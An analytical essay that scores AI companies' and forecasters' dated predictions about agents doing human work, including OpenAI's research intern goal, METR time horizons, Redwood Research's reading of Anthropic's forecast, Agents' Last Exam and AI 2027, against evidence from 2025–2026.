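Part of the 33-fold gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's scale uses newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on changes to METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take a newcomer about 80 minutes to five hours, leaving a gap of roughly two to seven times. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold from this source but replies that the gaps are larger. The adjustment also depends on whom OpenAI means by "a human" in its time estimates, which its September text doesn't specify.

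The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because it is an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and the difference between newcomers and insiders could account for that entire gap. The comparison understates the gap, since OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, and those should have had longer horizons.

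Naam's claim about slow growth depends on using the 80% horizon. In the rough calculation above, that horizon rose by only about 30% at OpenAI between March and October, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold over the same months, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. Agents improved a great deal on tasks of several hours but only a little on short ones. They were already fairly good at short tasks, and vague requests and broken tools account for more of the failures there. METR's own curves can show the same pattern.

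The 80% horizons in that calculation are well outside the two- to eight-hour range of the tasks it is based on, so Naam's figures should be better for short tasks. Naam also notes that OpenAI revised its method between September and November, and the two posts don't form one continuous record.

After these corrections, Naam's argument still holds for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a day's work. An agent that fails two times in three on such work can't do it unsupervised, whatever its benchmark horizon. The difference between company records and METR's chart doesn't make the chart wrong, but a forecaster who applies it to an employer's daily work has to shorten its horizons to account for context, vague instructions and quality. OpenAI's records are among the first that can be used to estimate by how much.

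### Two unpublished research questions

OpenAI limits its definition to well-defined tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly.

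Two cases can't establish a success rate, and both models are older than the ones OpenAI's researchers used in October. Researchers may also be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Still, the outcome fits what OpenAI's staff say about their agents, which is that they can build and run an experiment but are weaker at deciding which experiment would settle the question and whether the result means anything.

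This test doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the claim covers well-defined tasks and the test used an open question. It does show how much "well-defined" excludes. Someone has to turn an open question into a series of clear assignments, which is a large part of what senior people in a research group do for interns.

### Twice the pace, mostly with people in charge

METR has looked more closely at how much agents contribute inside an AI company, though at Anthropic and not at OpenAI. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and records of spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who quotes the report at length.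 ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If both of METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI.

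However, staff told METR that this help came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from work that AI did entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

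Agents can be very useful to a research group before they can finish long assignments unassisted. A researcher who corrects an agent four times in an afternoon may still get twice as much done as they would without it. OpenAI's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much faster its research is going.

Staff impressions also ran far ahead of the measured acceleration. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times their productivity without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if everyone had answered accurately about the work that agents help with, the company as a whole would have gained much less. If agents made half of all research work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long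 as before, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The index also consists of tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can increase other inputs, such as staff and computing power for experiments.

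### Did the forecast come true?

Under a lenient reading of the definition, OpenAI had its automated research intern on time. By September 2026, its researchers were giving agents well-defined tasks every day, and the agents completed a good share of those that take a person several hours. With a researcher correcting them, they almost certainly also finished some that would take a person a few days. That is all the definition requires, and the task length it mentions was public six months before the deadline.

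A strict reading would require an agent to take a well-defined assignment of a few days and, more often than not, return acceptable work without help. OpenAI has published no figure for assignments of that length, but its figures for shorter tasks make it unlikely that agents met this standard. In October, a month after the deadline, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unassisted. They could complete most three-day tasks only if the success rate rose with task length beyond eight hours.

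Employers don't hold interns to the strict standard either, since interns can ask questions and get comments on drafts. If over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, as in the six months before the September post, the success rate with help would be above 70%. The share of successes that involved an intervention has probably fallen as the models improved, so the true rate is likely lower, but it should still be well above 35%. OpenAI's agents may well have been working at an intern's level, under ordinary supervision, on assignments of up to a day.

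Whether agents matched human interns on assignments of a few days depends on how often the interns succeed, and OpenAI has published no such baseline. Agents are probably well behind if a summer intern at OpenAI completes 80% of three-day assignments with a few hours of guidance, but they may already be level if the figure is 30%. OpenAI could find out by giving interns and agents the same assignments and the same amount of a supervisor's time, then having researchers judge the results without knowing who produced them.

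## Company leaders' dated claims about AI workers

OpenAI published records of its agents' work, so outsiders can at least argue about whether it built its automated research intern on time. Leaders of other AI companies have also given dates for AI that does people's jobs, but outsiders have less evidence to check those dates against.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code (Fortune, 2025). In a longer transcript on Sportskeeda, he adds that "over time" AI engineers would build a lot of the code in Meta's apps instead of people. He therefore gave a date for having such an AI but not for replacing people with it.

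In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". The same month, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for AI policy. Anthropic wrote in its blog post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It uses "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can do whatever a person can do through a computer.

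Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an autumn 2025 analysis by the AI safety group, points out that Anthropic worded this forecast in different ways. Only the blog post, which says "we expect", commits Anthropic to late 2026 or early 2027. The recommendations themselves say that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that it "will be built during this Administration", a claim that can't be proven wrong until the administration ends in January 2029. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cites, says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

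The table checks the claims against the six things a gradable forecast must state. It uses the blog post's wording for Anthropic and the essay's description of powerful AI.

| What to state | Zuckerberg's engineer | Amodei's 90% of code | Anthropic's powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Writing code at Meta and similar companies | "the code", without saying whose | Most disciplines, and any work done through a computer |
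| Task length | Not stated | Not stated | "hours, days, or weeks" |
| Quality bar | "effectively" a "sort of" mid-level engineer | Not stated | Better than the most capable people |
| Supervision allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Works alone, but asks for clarification when necessary |
| Comparison group | Mid-level engineers | None | Nobel Prize winners |
| Date | End of 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

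Anthropic's claim is the most extreme and the most complete of the three, but it doesn't specify whether the "hours, days, or weeks" are the time a person would need or the time the AI spends working. These can differ greatly, as METR's and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed.

### A mid-level engineer by the end of 2025

A mid-level software engineer typically has a few years' experience and can take on several days' work with only occasional guidance. On a strict reading, Zuckerberg's claim requires an AI that can do the same about as reliably.

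On the strict reading, the claim was false, because no agent came close by the deadline. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tidy test tasks of nearly five hours. For engineering work inside AI companies, Redwood Research guessed that the equivalent task length in October 2025 was about an hour and a half. OpenAI's records begin slightly after the deadline, but even in March 2026 its agents completed only 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

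A lenient reader could count the claim as true, but only by ignoring "mid-level", the word that made it more than a prediction of better coding tools. Given the hedges "effectively" and "sort of", such a reader could require only an AI that writes useful code when an engineer directs it. Several companies had that by the end of 2025. Whether Meta did depends on whether another company's product counts, because the tools that excited its executives in early 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Code.

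Zuckerberg also said "probably". Even with perfect judgment, someone who gives events a 60% chance will be wrong 40% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of how well Zuckerberg forecasts.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's deadline was September 2025 at the latest. If "the code" means all code written anywhere, the claim was false. Redwood Research also thinks it didn't come true, but calls the situation somewhat complicated because AI probably wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its projects, and a larger share of single-use scripts. On a lenient reading that counts only Anthropic's code, including those scripts, AI's share might have been near 90%.

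Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have been weak evidence of an AI worker, since writing code is only one step in producing software. When Claude was already writing much of their code, Anthropic's employees estimated that it made them 20% to 40% faster. Amodei also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all the code, but that claim can't be graded because of the word "may".

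Zuckerberg made a similar forecast in April 2025. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* gives his deadline as 12 to 18 months, which ran out in October 2026, and says his forecast had changed since January. To show whether he was right, Meta would need to publish the share of its code that AI writes and explain how it counts lines that an engineer has edited.

### Zuckerberg's second thoughts

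On 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta employees that the "trajectory of the agentic development over at least the last four months" hadn't "really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen quote him in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, and Reuters heard a recording of the meeting.

Meta had acted on the expectation. Its executives were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code when they planned a reorganisation in January and February. In May, Meta laid off about 10% of its staff and moved some 7,000 people to AI-focused teams. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet".

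The remark covers roughly March to June 2026, so it isn't evidence about his claim for 2025. It also doesn't show that agents had stopped improving, since in those months METR added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours to its chart, in line with a doubling about every four months. But a company that expects progress to speed up will be overstaffed in some teams and understaffed in others if the pace stays the same. Meta's executives may also have been looking at how much work agents got done in the company, which rises more slowly than benchmark scores.

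Zuckerberg then gave a new deadline. He said he expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, which means by early January 2027 at the latest. He didn't say how to measure those benefits, so Meta could cite almost any improvement as confirmation.

### How Redwood Research made Anthropic's forecast checkable

Nobody can test directly whether an AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Redwood Research instead asked what work such a system could take over, given that Anthropic also describes it as running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It arrived at three abilities:

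1. AI can carry on AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. In most scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research work that people at a given company or laboratory could do remotely.
3. AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

For the third, Redwood Research suggests that AI should be able to do more than a quarter of remote white-collar work in the United States if companies used it for that and regulation allowed it. AI doesn't have to take over all these jobs at once, since there might not be enough computing power. The definition therefore tests AI's ability, regardless of how quickly employers adopt it.

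Redwood Research takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allows Anthropic until the start of July. Under its rule, the forecast is clearly false if AI obviously has none of the three abilities by then. This is generous, because the forecast would not be clearly false if AI could do AI research but not most office jobs. Redwood Research considers the first ability the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

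Redwood Research also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50% and "could" perhaps 25%, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Its own estimate was 6%. A single outcome can't show which was the better forecaster, though a failure would favour the lower estimate by almost two to one, since the two estimates imply a 94% and a 50% chance of failure.

To avoid waiting until July 2027, Redwood Research worked out what should happen earlier if powerful AI were to arrive in March 2027. It started from the scenario *AI 2027* and compressed its remaining steps into about 60% of the time. The table lists engineering tasks inside an AI company. Each task's length is the time a capable engineer would need without special knowledge of the project.

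| Date | Tasks that AI completes more often than not | Speed of research engineers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | Not applicable |

On this path, AI could do the job of a junior research engineer with a little management in September 2026. Redwood Research itself expected much slower progress. It predicted that by December, AI would complete tasks of nearly a day and make engineers 1.75 times as fast. If the June milestones had been met, Redwood was committed to raising its estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%.

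### Where things stood in autumn 2026

OpenAI's records are the closest available check on the task lengths, although Anthropic's agents may have done better or worse. The rough calculation from those records put the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours in October 2026. If OpenAI's time estimates are for someone who already knows the code, a newcomer might need 5 to 18 times as long, or 11 to 40 hours. At best, agents were between the March and June milestones. They were far from completing most tasks that take many months, which the path required by September.

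But Redwood Research was too cautious in some respects. It extended METR's trend and expected a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May.

AI may also have sped up research more than Redwood Research expected. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply that using AI made its progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Redwood Research had calculated that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Together, these figures would mean that AI sped up Anthropic's engineers by far more than the 1.75 times Redwood Research forecast for December. This comparison is unreliable because METR's estimate is very uncertain and AI also helps with parts of research other than engineering. But a company's research can evidently speed up a good deal while its agents still fail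 most day-long assignments.

METR could best settle Anthropic's forecast by repeating its review of the company in June 2027 and asking whether AI could continue the research with almost nobody involved. In October 2026, METR found AI mainly assisting people. A change that large within eight months looks unlikely, even at Anthropic's faster pace.

### Agents' Last Exam

Assessing Redwood Research's third ability, doing most remote white-collar jobs, requires evidence from many more occupations. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a University of California, Berkeley, benchmark that covers 55 kinds of digital work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Sun wanted to test predictions that "AI agents will surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027". Sun doesn't name who made these predictions, but Anthropic's forecast is close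 to them in content and date.

More than 250 professionals contributed tasks from projects they had completed. The tasks would take a person anywhere from hours to weeks. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, extract a company's accounts from its annual report or work out legal fees from a billing register. It gets a computer with the necessary programs and up to five hours. Only 4.3% of runs reached that limit, so more time alone would probably not have helped much.

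Software does most of the grading. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to earn any points. For example, an agent's instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurate the finished part would be. The headline figure counts only tasks that earn full credit.

The best agent in June 2026, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 26.2% of the tasks. The 0% figure that many readers saw is the score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the hardest group of tasks. That agent passed 14.1% of all tasks.

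| Group of tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (59 tasks) | 42.4% | 23.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| Last-Exam (35 tasks) | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | 26.2% | 14.1% |

The 0% largely results from how Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks. They reserved the last group for the hardest work, on which most agents pass nothing. That group has only 35 tasks, so Codex's 8.6% is three passes, and an agent with no passes could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. Opus 4.7 passed two of these tasks in a different scaffold, Cursor.

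Strict grading explains less of the result here than it did in *DAYJOB*. Even with partial credit, Codex earned 13.8 out of 100 on the hardest group and Claude Code earned 2.1. Agents that had nearly finished would have scored higher, although an agent that fails a condition like the one about collisions loses credit for everything else.

Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when a professional would have used specialist software. A person new to the field might do the same, but would usually have a colleague to ask which program to use.

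Scores have risen quickly since June.

| Date | Best agent | Public tasks | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 149 | 26.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 152 | 30.6% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 147 | 38.2% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw | 122 (version 1.1) | 45.9% |

The July figure comes from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and the later ones come from two Snorkel AI leaderboards, *Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Part of the last increase comes from the new set of tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the old set and 43.4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% and 42.6%. On the old tasks, the best score rose by about 12 points between June and the autumn, which is still fast. The version 1.1 leaderboard has no separate score for the hardest tasks, so it doesn't show whether agents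 improved on those.

The best agent of November 2026 failed more than half of the tasks, all based on projects that a professional had finished. This is good evidence against agents having surpassed people in almost all jobs by then. It doesn't show how far behind they were, because other professionals might also fail many of these tasks, especially in five hours. The benchmark also provides little evidence about some professions, such as law, which accounts for only two of the 122 tasks.

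### Commercial interests and unreleased models

Zuckerberg and Amodei both benefit when people believe AI workers are coming soon. Meta was set to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which investors will accept more readily if they expect AI to replace a lot of expensive labour. Anthropic sells AI agents, and it made its forecast while trying to influence government policy. Telling officials that powerful AI would arrive during their time in office gave them a good reason to listen to a company that builds it.

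Zuckerberg's July remark is more credible than his January 2025 claim, because he made it to employees and it didn't help Meta's case to investors. But he was explaining why a painful reorganisation hadn't produced the intended results, and slow technical progress is a more comfortable explanation than poor planning. He did also admit that executives had misjudged the timing. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, then said Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry, not Meta in particular. Wang had his own reason to say this, because he is responsible for Meta's models.

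Company leaders see models before the public does, and people often cite this as a reason to trust their forecasts. Early access should help most with forecasts a few months ahead, when the models in question already exist or are in training. Amodei's claim about 90% of code was that kind of forecast, and it failed on all but the most lenient reading. At Meta, Wang said in July that an unreleased model had caught up with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's customers could already use. Zuckerberg would therefore not have learned much about the best agents from seeing Meta's own models early.

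Some outsiders have now seen unreleased systems too. METR's review of Anthropic found faster progress than the public could see, but no AI that could replace the company's researchers.

Some dates that companies announce are goals rather than predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's dates for automated AI research as internal goals and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A company can sensibly plan for an outcome it thinks has a 20% chance, but readers who see only the date will probably assume the company thinks it more likely than not.

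Leaders who know more than the public could show it by publishing forecasts for the next few months, each with a probability and a measure. Redwood Research looked for such forecasts from Anthropic for early 2026 and found none apart from Amodei's remarks about code.

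## AI 2027 and expert panels, scored against results

Zuckerberg and Amodei gave dates but few checkable details. Some independent forecasters have given numbers, or described the coming years in enough detail to compare with events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year.

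*AI 2027* describes faster progress than some of the people who worked on it expected. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. In *AI 2027* it arrives in March 2027. Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030, and that of three professional forecasters was 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic's models had 2027 as one of the most likely single years, but gave the later years more probability in total. Progress can therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* and still match or beat Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians.

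### Agents that "function more like employees"

*AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025, personal assistants would be able to order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but would struggle to find users. Coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs and make large changes on their own, "sometimes saving hours or even days". Agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

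AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges nearly all of this accurate. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, did struggle to gain widespread use, while use of Claude Code grew more than tenfold in three months. The graders concede that few people gave agents instructions through chat programs, and that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected.

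The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and their wording made them easy to get right. "More like employees" has no quality bar or comparison group, and two cases would be enough to make "sometimes" saving days true. The predictions describe the products of 2025 well, but they include no estimate of how often an agent would finish an assignment.

### Sixty-five percent of the predicted pace

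For numerical predictions, the graders estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, companies reach that value in June. The actual increase took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third.

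Progress was also slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The graders averaged the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, and got a pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarize as roughly 65%. Averaging all 15 predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the graders didn't want those to dominate the result. Their choice is reasonable, but it changes the estimated pace by as much as all of 2025's surprises might.

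At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, so events that *AI 2027* puts in January 2027 would happen around December 2027. Using the same adjustment, the graders estimated that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and research staff.

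Two of the inputs show how much a measured pace can depend on the predicted trajectory or the estimated starting point. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace that AI 2027's model actually implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. The measure of how much AI speeds up software research scored only 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had believed at the time, so even a real improvement over the year left it near where the scenario began.

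### From 75% to five months ahead

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% as a single figure. Progress may have sped up, but the update also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the old ones about benchmarks in mid-2025, where the SWE-bench result had been poor, and about computing power in late 2025.

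They also graded the scenario's account of 2026 so far. They considered the early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by one survey.

Then in November the same group announced that one important quantity had overtaken the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI was making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That sounds higher than 1.7, but overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers can't speed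 up so easily. If software research accounts for half of progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, and s is its speed-up, then

0.5 + 0.5 × s = 1.7, so s = 2.4.

This result depends on an uncertain estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were 1.3 times instead of 2. If AI accounted for the same share of that acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.2 times, s would be about 1.5, and Anthropic would be behind the scenario.

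Time horizons suggest the opposite. AI Futures Project calculated that a trajectory as fast as *AI 2027* would have an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours, and three more doublings by December would bring it to only 25 hours. But the group's newer model puts the horizon for the same speed at about a year, so the group evidently doesn't know what horizon its own scenario implies.

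### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This milestone is reached once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table shows the median dates from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August update.

| Forecaster | Around the start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
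|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | No forecast | No forecast | January 2029 |

The medians moved about a year and a half earlier in April, mainly because METR's horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project calculated that using Lifland's requirement in Kokotajlo's model, with their doubling times matched, delays the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. Most of their disagreement in April therefore came from the required horizon, which no test result so far can settle.

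In August they preferred a method that avoids this number. It assumes that the speed-up from AI coding, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, but they guessed the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

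The November update changed the milestone as well as the dates. All its forecasters now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such a system would be far more competent than a junior professional in every office profession.

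As late as August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. Such a surprise is a reason both to update the forecast and to distrust the model. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the move to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

A reader of the April update objected that an automated coder is hard to recognise, because its definition depends on a choice no company will face, between giving up its engineers and giving up its AI. A company that gave up either would fall behind competitors that kept both. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism and asked for a better idea. It would be easier to observe whether employers accept the assignments an AI finishes, but that would be a much less dramatic milestone than the one the forecasters want to date.

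### "The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil"

*AI 2027* makes its most specific claim about junior staff in its section for late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs". In the text that Bmann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, "the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil" because "the AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree", but people who can manage and check teams of AIs "are making a killing".

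Young programmers were having a hard time by then. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*, by seldo, uses a chart that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab built from the records of the payroll company ADP. The chart shows employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 down 19% from its peak in late 2022, while employment grew in every age group over 30.

In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which the blogger Haldar describes, had put the fall at about 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. Relative figures like these exclude changes that affect all young workers alike, such as a recession, whereas the 19% fall in young developers' employment includes them.

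Their August paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and a September study by Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment. Neither conflicts with the gap among young workers. As an invented example, suppose the most exposed occupations would normally employ 20% of recent graduates and now employ 19% fewer of them. That affects 3.8% of graduates, and if three quarters of them find other work, graduate unemployment rises by about one percentage point. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports an unemployment rate of 5.6% for new graduates in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. A one-point rise would be noticeable, but it could also have other causes.

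Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI explains. According to the blogger Overfield, the New York Fed found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT existed, and found no clear difference between junior and senior hiring within those occupations. Many technology companies also overhired during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and cut jobs when interest rates rose.

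The payroll data show young developers losing ground while older ones gain. This seems to contradict the New York Fed's second finding, but that finding is based on advertised openings, which show whom companies say they want, while payrolls show who has a job. AI replacing juniors would widen the age gap, but an ordinary hiring freeze could also produce part of it, because young people's employment falls first when they are still looking for their first jobs and older people already have theirs.

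On a lenient reading, *AI 2027* was right that the market for junior engineers would be in trouble. It deserves only modest credit, because the decline had begun more than two years before the scenario came out. A test of the forecast would compare the change after April 2025 with what the earlier trend implied. The scenario gives no number for this, and its figures of 65% and 75% don't include the passage.

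The reason AI 2027 gives, that agents can do "everything taught by a CS degree", is harder to grade. Agents may come close, because a degree consists largely of well-specified assignments and exams with known answers, which suit them well. But juniors also have to work in unfamiliar code with vague instructions. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most day-long research tasks without help. Companies can cut junior hiring even if agents don't match juniors, as long as seniors with agents get through enough of the work or managers expect that they soon will.

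### A year-end forecast reached in May

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what METR's best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already within that range with more than seven months of the year left.

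The best horizon can only go down if METR re-estimates it, so the panel's median was almost certain to end up too low unless progress stopped. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that METR's November update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks of about a working week, presumably at a 50% success rate. If Astra's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, as Mythos Preview's was, it would be around eight hours, or two to three times what the panel expected. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the panel would have underestimated progress by four or five months when forecasting about eight months ahead.

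The panel also underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult competition-style programming problems. The median forecast was 14%, and the best model reached 33%.

These misses don't necessarily make the panel's members bad forecasters. The median doesn't show how widely they disagreed, and some of them probably expected more. Anyone who relied on the older, slower doubling time would also have forecast far too little progress. But the panel's forecasts shouldn't be used as a cautious upper limit on what agents will do on tests of this kind.

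### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured 50% horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

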